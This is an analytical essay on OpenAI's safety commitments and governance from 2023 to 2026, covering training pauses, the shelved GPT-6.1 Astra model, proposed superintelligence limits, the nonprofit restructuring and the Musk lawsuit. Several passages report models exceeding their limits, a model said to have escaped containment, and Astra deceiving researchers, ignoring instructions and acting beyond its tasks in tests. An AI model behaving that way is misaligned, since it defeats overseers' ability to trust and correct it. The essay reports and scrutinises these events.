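In April 2026 Altman wrote that he expected OpenAI would at times have to work with governments and other developers on serious safety problems "before proceeding further with our work". On 28 July employees of the leading laboratories, including some senior executives, published the open letter "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they wanted the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary. The 2023 letter, by contrast, had asked the laboratories to slow down. Mowshowitz,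 in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, noted that both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed "Pacing the Frontier".

The companies could easily endorse it because it did not yet require them to give anything up. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described a problem in which no laboratory can risk slowing down alone. Every company may prefer that all of them slow down, but any company that slows by itself falls behind, so each keeps going.

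OpenAI then slowed down on its own. On 7 August it announced that it might have a model at the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements. On 18 August it disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release, and said that its largest planned training run remained on hold. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reported that the company had never before paused parts of its development over safety, and that the framework had committed it to doing so at the Critical level.

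Both this pause and the one in September followed incidents during training or testing in which OpenAI's models exceeded their limits. The company told reporters that its new safeguards in August were "not a direct reaction" to the incident that summer. This is hard to reconcile with its announcement, where it listed the incident first of two developments that had made the work more urgent.

Other developers didn't follow. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the behaviour that might call for such a pause, and said of the two companies that "neither is stopping". Anthropic had once promised to pause if it discovered certain capabilities, but it weakened that language in February 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

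On 6 September Pachocki published "An Alien Mind", in which he hoped that voluntary slowdowns would become common until there were shared safety bars. He also gave the best argument for continuing to train, writing that other people's AI will attack computer systems and that some agents will pursue their own objectives. Defenders will need powerful, aligned AI to secure infrastructure, stop rogue agents as they act and invent new protections. A company that stopped training would leave defenders with weaker tools than the attackers had.

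This is a good reason to put existing models in defenders' hands quickly, but a weaker one for training much smarter models, because each new model a laboratory trains for defence may itself leak, misbehave or spur a rival. Pachocki warned against letting defence become "an excuse for recklessness". He promised that OpenAI would hold off further scaling on its own if necessary, but thought this insufficient and named third-party auditors, government agencies and international bodies as possible enforcers.

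Mowshowitz collected responses in *An Alien Mind Jakub Pachocki Warns Us*. He thought Pachocki's account of the situation was probably the best by anyone inside a major laboratory, and added that it "still has to cash out into action". Micah Carroll, who works on preparedness at OpenAI, wrote that it is hard to rely on every developer to slow down voluntarily when necessary. Without shared standards, Carroll argued, "we're just waiting on other incidents".

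Siddiqui's *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (2026) reports that within days Altman was discussing, at a staff meeting, a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, though agreement looked difficult. OpenAI had also stopped taking new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was so short of compute. On 20 September (the date given in TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment*, 2026), another incident led the company to pause training and testing of its most capable models until 1 October.

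During that pause, on 28 September, OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, which had been due in October. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported this as a decision about safety. In internal tests, the model failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted beyond its assigned tasks, according to *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026).

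### Foresight or reaction

OpenAI can fairly claim to have done what it said it would. Altman wrote in 2023 that the company would become more cautious as its systems approached AGI, and it then wrote down thresholds, tested its models against them and acted when one came close. Both the restrictions of 7 August and the decision on GPT-6.1 Astra followed test results, and the Astra decision is the clearest case of OpenAI giving up a product for safety. Scott Alexander had complained in Astral Codex Ten that the company's good behaviour was always due at some indefinite point in the future, but some of it came in 2026.

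The record on training is less flattering. OpenAI paused its most capable models in September only after something had gone wrong, and the August pause followed both an incident and a worrying test. One pause lasted two weeks and the other eleven days. OpenAI decided when each began and what would end it. It had also launched Astra by 11 September, within five weeks of saying that it could not rule out a Critical level of capability. The new safeguards may well have justified the launch, but OpenAI made that judgement itself and stood to gain from launching.

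On balance, OpenAI planned ahead for releases, where it had written rules in advance, but mostly reacted to events in training, where its monitoring and security rules had not kept up. Companies can also act before an incident. On 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay the start of its next model's training by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reported that Amodei said no specific security incident had prompted the delay. This was also one company's own decision, but it was made before training began.

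### Limits on superintelligence

On the same day, Altman and Brockman published their own proposal, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, which called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". The limits could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew, but a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient before passing each threshold. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than lose human control of the future, and that its September pause had come "at a real competitive cost". Shared rules would keep a company from falling behind because it was careful.

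They suggested perplexity as the measure, which scores how well a model predicts text. A model that gives the correct next piece of text a probability of one in eight, on a geometric average, has a perplexity of 8. If that probability improves to one in four, its perplexity falls to 4. Perplexity has an advantage over the limits on compute that Altman proposed in 2023, because a cap on compute would miss gains from better algorithms, which can produce a smarter model from the same number of chips.

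But perplexity measures only how well a model predicts text. After a model has learned to do this, developers give it much of its skill at reasoning and acting through reinforcement learning, which can make it far more capable without improving its predictions. The training that OpenAI paused in August was reinforcement learning. Developers would also have to score their models on the same unseen text, divided into the same units, or their perplexity scores would not be comparable.

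Altman and Brockman thought the first threshold should depend on whether people can still monitor what models do. Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they did not say where the threshold should be, who would check that developers kept to it, or what would happen to a developer that didn't, though Pachocki had listed possible checkers in September. Landymore responded sarcastically to Altman's concern about the speed of AI: "If only there was someone who could do something about it."

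## Shared benefits, shared governance and OpenAI's structure

Audits and pauses cost an AI company money, so a company that answers to ordinary shareholders has a reason to avoid them. In the 2023 statement, Altman wrote that OpenAI had tried to build a corporate structure that "aligns our incentives with a good outcome". He also wanted it to serve his principle that the "benefits of, access to, and governance of AGI" should be shared widely and fairly.

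A company can share access, profits or decision-making without sharing the other two. It could let everybody use its model but keep the profits and make every decision itself. It could also give away most of its profits while letting hardly anyone use the model.

### Who should have access

In his comments on Altman's draft, Soares agreed that the benefits of AGI should be shared, but he likened equal access to AGI to "a nuclear bomb in every household". He expected the earliest AGIs to be able to overpower the rest of the world, and thought broad access would become essential only after that danger had passed. He also doubted that a committee should design the plan for averting the world's destruction. He didn't want a small group to rule in secret, but he found "public consultation" too vague to endorse until somebody proposed a procedure. Altman left the principle unchanged.

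Altman argued that access would spread power, improve research and bring in more people's ideas. He made the point about power more strongly in "Our principles" in April 2026, describing the alternative to decentralized power as "a small handful of companies using and controlling superintelligence". If a few companies keep the best AI to themselves, everybody else has to trust them and can do little if they abuse that trust.

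Each argument is stronger for a different kind of system. Denying the public access to a chatbot that drafts letters would improve safety very little. If a system can design a new pathogen, one malicious user in a million may be too many. Other users' copies of the system would protect them only if it were as good at stopping a pathogen as at making one. Altman conceded part of this in 2026, when he wrote that OpenAI might at times have to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience".

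### The cap, the nonprofit and the Charter clause

OpenAI introduced the profit cap in 2019 and set it at 100 times the investment for its first outside investors. An investor who put in $10 million could receive at most $1 billion. If that investor's share of the profits came to $5 billion, the other $4 billion would go to the nonprofit.

Altman said the cap shared the benefits with society and removed the incentive to "capture value without bound" by releasing something catastrophically dangerous. But an investor who has made 20 times their money still gains from every further dollar, so the cap changes incentives only for investors who have reached it or expect to. It would matter mostly if AGI made OpenAI's owners extremely rich.

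Altman wrote that OpenAI's nonprofit could override for-profit interests, cancel the company's obligations to shareholders if safety required it, and sponsor a vast experiment in universal basic income (regular payments to everyone). In May 2023 he told the US Senate that AGI technologies were "explicitly reserved for the Nonprofit to govern".

The Charter clause commits OpenAI to stop competing with and start assisting a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" if it comes close to building AGI before OpenAI does. The Charter leaves the details to case-by-case agreements but gives "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years" as a typical trigger.

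Soares called the clause "really cool". Scott Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten, thought it was a great start but asked who would decide whether a project had a better-than-even chance, what counted as AGI, and which projects were value-aligned and safety-conscious. He wanted OpenAI to publish firmer plans in advance, perhaps with outside experts, so that it couldn't change the criteria later. He set a reminder to check in March 2024 whether anything had come of it.

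### The board removes Altman

On 17 November 2023 the nonprofit's board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Two of the four directors behind the decision, Toner and McCauley, had reviewed "Planning for AGI and Beyond" nine months earlier. Microsoft offered jobs to Altman and to any staff who followed him, and nearly all of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave. Within five days the board agreed to take him back, and Toner and McCauley gave up their seats. A law firm's review concluded in March 2024 that his conduct had not required his removal, and he rejoined the board.

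The nonprofit's board used the power Altman had advertised when it dismissed him, but it lost the dispute that followed. Its legal authority was never in doubt, but it still needed people to run the company, and they sided with Altman. The directors also explained their decision badly, so the episode is weaker evidence of what would happen if a board stopped a dangerous release and gave clear reasons. *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings*, from the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen, argued that OpenAI had clearly functioned as a for-profit corporation since the month of the dismissal at the latest.

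### The 2025 restructuring

Altman's return set off the effort to restructure, according to Audacy's *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure*. The new board's stated reason was that the mission would require far more capital, as Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose* (2025) recounts. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed that the for-profit run the business by itself and the nonprofit hire staff for charitable work in health care, education and science.

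Opponents organized a campaign called Not For Private Gain, whose *An Open Letter* argued that the founders chose a nonprofit because they believed the public would be harmed if a commercial company developed AGI. It quoted Brockman as saying that "our goal isn't to be the ones to build it". If so, needing more capital to stay in the race is a poor reason to weaken the nonprofit. OpenAI can reply that its Charter says it must be at the cutting edge because "policy and safety advocacy alone would be insufficient". OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) told California that a separate petition from nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations rested on "serious misconceptions".

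By then OpenAI had already backed down, agreeing in May 2025 that the nonprofit would keep control after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware and California. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) explains that the state's attorney general represents the people a nonprofit exists to benefit, in this case "all of humanity".

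OpenAI completed the restructuring on 28 October 2025. The for-profit became a public benefit corporation, a company that must pursue a stated public purpose as well as its shareholders' interests. The nonprofit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received 26 percent of it, worth about $130 billion, according to OpenAI's *Our structure*. Microsoft held about 27 percent, and employees and other investors held the rest. All now held ordinary shares, with no cap on returns. The Foundation also received a warrant that will give it more shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. In *Built to benefit everyone*, OpenAI's chair, Taylor (2025), wrote that the nonprofit now had "a direct path to major resources before AGI arrives".

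The new arrangement leaves the Foundation better off if OpenAI is an ordinary success, but probably much worse off if OpenAI makes the extreme profits the cap was designed for. Under the old arrangement, the nonprofit reportedly held about 2 percent, plus everything above the caps. OpenAI hasn't disclosed what the caps added up to, but if the total was $1 trillion and OpenAI eventually made $400 billion in profit, the nonprofit would get about $8 billion under the old arrangement and $104 billion under the new one. If OpenAI made $10 trillion, the nonprofit would get more than $9 trillion under the old arrangement and $2.6 trillion under the new one, plus whatever the warrant added.

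Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025) called the result a substantial improvement on the first plan, but still contrary to the charitable mission. It raised the concern that the warrant gives the Foundation a reason to favour speed, even though the Foundation's safety committee is supposed to be able to stop a release.

The attorneys general attached 20 conditions. The most important are below, with Not For Private Gain's (2026) assessment of their status in September 2026.

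| Condition | Status in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| The Foundation alone appoints the company's directors | Met |
| On safety and security, directors consider only the mission | In the company's certificate of incorporation; the campaign doubted that OpenAI followed it in practice |
| The Foundation's safety committee can halt a release, even one that OpenAI's risk thresholds permit | Met; the committee had formally requested two delays |
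| A second director serves only on the Foundation's board within a year | Nobody named, with the deadline in late October |
| The company reports publicly each year on its progress toward the mission | No report yet; the first was due soon |
| The company publishes the Charter | Met |

These terms are firmer than anything in the 2023 statement. The California Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) names the court that will settle disputes. But the Foundation is still poorly placed to restrain the company. In September all its directors except Zico Kolter, who chairs the safety committee, also sat on the company's board. Two directors who joined both boards in July run businesses that are significant OpenAI customers. The Foundation had no known staff for overseeing the company. Taylor testified that the Foundation was a "grantmaking organization" and that the company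 was the part that "ensures safety". The company's other shareholders can also dismiss its directors by a two-thirds vote, though no more than a third of the board in a year.

Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was "illusory", because there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the for-profit. That claim now goes too far, since Kolter testified in 2026 that nobody had resisted the two delays the committee asked for. But he didn't reveal why the committee asked for them, so outsiders can't tell whether it has ever stopped something the company badly wanted to release.

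On the day the restructuring closed, OpenAI added a notice to the top of the 2023 statement, warning that it "contains outdated information about our structure". The text underneath still describes the cap in the present tense.

The nonprofit also lost its reserved right to govern AGI. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traced a related protection in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft, which originally licensed only pre-AGI technology. One version reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could earn its earliest investors their maximum profits, about $100 billion. In October 2025 the companies assigned an independent panel to verify any claim to have reached AGI. In April 2026 they made OpenAI's payments to Microsoft "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and Willison concluded that the AGI clause was dead.

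### Musk's lawsuit

Musk, who left OpenAI's board in 2018 and runs a rival AI developer, sued Altman and OpenAI in 2024, alleging that they had broken a commitment to remain a nonprofit. He asked the court to direct $150 billion to a charitable trust and unwind the for-profit company, Fortune (2026) reported. He also wanted Altman and Brockman removed. OpenAI denied that anyone had made such a promise. Its lawyer told the court that Musk's money had come without conditions, according to Michigan Public (2026).

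On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial, an advisory jury took two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reported that the judge adopted the verdict and dismissed his claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether OpenAI had breached a charitable trust, so the verdict doesn't vindicate the restructuring. Several witnesses called Altman untruthful, a complaint close to the board's in 2023. Musk promised to appeal, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Jury Hands Victory to Sam Altman and OpenAI*.

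### Two sets of principles

When Altman published "Our principles" in April 2026, some journalists took it as a replacement for the Charter. *OpenAI just changed its principles* (Desmarais, 2026) reported that OpenAI would no longer step aside for a safer project. *OpenAI redefines its mission* (heise online, 2026) described Altman as rewriting the company's principles.

They were right that the new text omits the promise to stop competing. It also omits the Charter's statement that OpenAI's "primary fiduciary duty is to humanity". The closest it comes to the old promise is Altman's expectation that OpenAI would sometimes have to work with others on safety before proceeding. This commitment is weaker because it doesn't specify when it would apply or require OpenAI to help a rival finish first.

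But OpenAI did not withdraw the Charter, which was still on its website, including the clause, in September 2026. The agreement with California obliges OpenAI to publish the Charter, and Delaware's terms have the company use the Charter's principles to carry out its mission. OpenAI therefore has two sets of principles and hasn't explained how they fit together, although Altman promised in the newer one to be transparent about "when, how, and why our operating principles change". The clause is also hard to enforce because, as Not For Private Gain pointed out, it would have to be in the company's certificate of incorporation to be legally binding, and it isn't.

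In its September review, the campaign asked OpenAI to confirm the commitment and describe any preparations for carrying it out, but did not argue that the clause's condition had been met. Arguably, the condition is close to being met. Altman said in a 2026 interview that he expected OpenAI to have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of the year. If he was right, a rival of similar strength, such as Anthropic, would probably have a better-than-even chance of success within two years. However, the clause applies to a project that gets close "before we do", which may exclude one that is merely level. OpenAI would also still be judging whether Anthropic was safety-conscious enough, and Alexander's questions remain unanswered.

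OpenAI's dealings with Anthropic that February were not encouraging. Anthropic had refused to remove safeguards against using its model for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop working with it. OpenAI was already in talks with the Pentagon and soon signed a deal. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman told staff the Pentagon would accept essentially the same limits from OpenAI. The deal didn't break the clause, which concerns the last stage before AGI, but OpenAI took business that a rival had lost by insisting on safeguards.

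### Sharing in practice

OpenAI has done more to share access than to share benefits or governance. Anyone can use a version of ChatGPT for free, and in January 2026 the company announced that it would test advertisements in its free and cheapest paid tiers, according to Cravath's *Artificial Intelligence Insights* (2026). Advertising helps pay for people who can't afford a subscription, but it also gives OpenAI a reason to keep them using ChatGPT for longer. In August 2025 the company released gpt-oss, its first language models since GPT-2 that anyone could download and run. Releasing such models gives users more power than a free chatbot does, because they can modify the models without OpenAI's permission, but OpenAI can't recall the models if they prove dangerous. The company has kept its strongest models on its own servers, which is consistent with Soares's argument and also helps its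 business.

In June 2026 Altman and Pachocki published a plan for what they called OpenAI's third phase. The company's goals were to automate AI research, speed up economic growth and give every person in the world a "personal AGI", a phrase that Gizmodo's *OpenAI Joins Anthropic in Call for International AI Watchdog* followed with "whatever that means". *Sam Altman Says OpenAI Is Entering Its Third Phase, Shares Plan* (2026) quoted the plan as saying that a good future could not be one in which "a small number of institutions control most of the capability". OpenAI announced the day the plan came out that it had confidentially filed to sell shares to the public.

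A personal AGI for everyone is almost exactly what Soares had warned against. OpenAI's plan partly answers him by calling for an international organization that could slow frontier development "when needed", but The Decoder thought this was hard to reconcile with the company's own goals. The plan also treats access as a way to share power, but a company that runs everyone's AGI can change its behaviour, raise its price or switch it off. The Decoder's *Sam Altman outlines five principles* had made a similar criticism of "Our principles", where Altman contrasted a few powerful companies with empowered users and left out a market of many competing providers.

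OpenAI has shared governance much less. In 2023 Altman promised to experiment with outside input and to consult the public. OpenAI funded ten small projects that year on democratic ways to set rules for AI, and in 2025 it asked about a thousand people how its models should behave and changed some of its rules in response. These exercises dealt with how chatbots should behave, and nobody consulted the public in this way on whether to remove the cap or train a much stronger model. The attorneys general negotiated over the restructuring on the public's behalf, but they did so under charity law and not at OpenAI's invitation.

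The Foundation has been slow to spend its money. In October 2025 it announced a $25 billion commitment to curing diseases and protecting society against AI's risks, but gave no timetable. It made its first full-time hires the following March and planned to spend at least $1 billion over the next year. That was about half a percent of the value of its stake, which had reached close to $200 billion by September. US law requires private foundations to pay out roughly 5 percent a year, which would be $10 billion. The rule doesn't apply to the Foundation, and shares in an unlisted company are hard to turn into cash, but such slow spending is difficult to reconcile with Altman's forecast of AGI within months.

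OpenAI also proposed that several AI companies each give the Trump administration a 5 percent stake. This could share AI's profits more widely, but OpenAI didn't say whether its own 5 percent would come from the Foundation's holding. If it did, OpenAI's other investors would give up nothing.

### OpenAI and lawmakers

Altman's 2023 proposal for a federal licensing agency would have given elected governments real power over OpenAI, though it might also have kept out smaller competitors. OpenAI soon lobbied for lighter regulation. Time reported in June 2023 that the company had pressed European officials to soften their AI Act. In 2024 OpenAI opposed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety plans and outside audits, arguing that such rules should be federal. In March 2025 it asked the federal government for relief from state AI laws, and in May Altman told senators that requiring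 government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead. In September 2026, after the summer's incidents, OpenAI again asked for mandatory testing.

Congress had passed no comparable federal law, so opposing the state bills left OpenAI largely free to regulate itself in the meantime, though a company can reasonably want one national law instead of fifty state laws.

In 2025 Brockman and his wife also gave $25 million to MAGA Inc., a political fund supporting Trump, and he helped to finance Leading the Future, a fund with more than $100 million in commitments that campaigns against candidates who favour strict state regulation of AI. The money was his own, not OpenAI's. Still, "Our principles" calls for democratic processes to make the key decisions about AI, and The Decoder asked how that would work while people at AI laboratories spend millions to influence elections.
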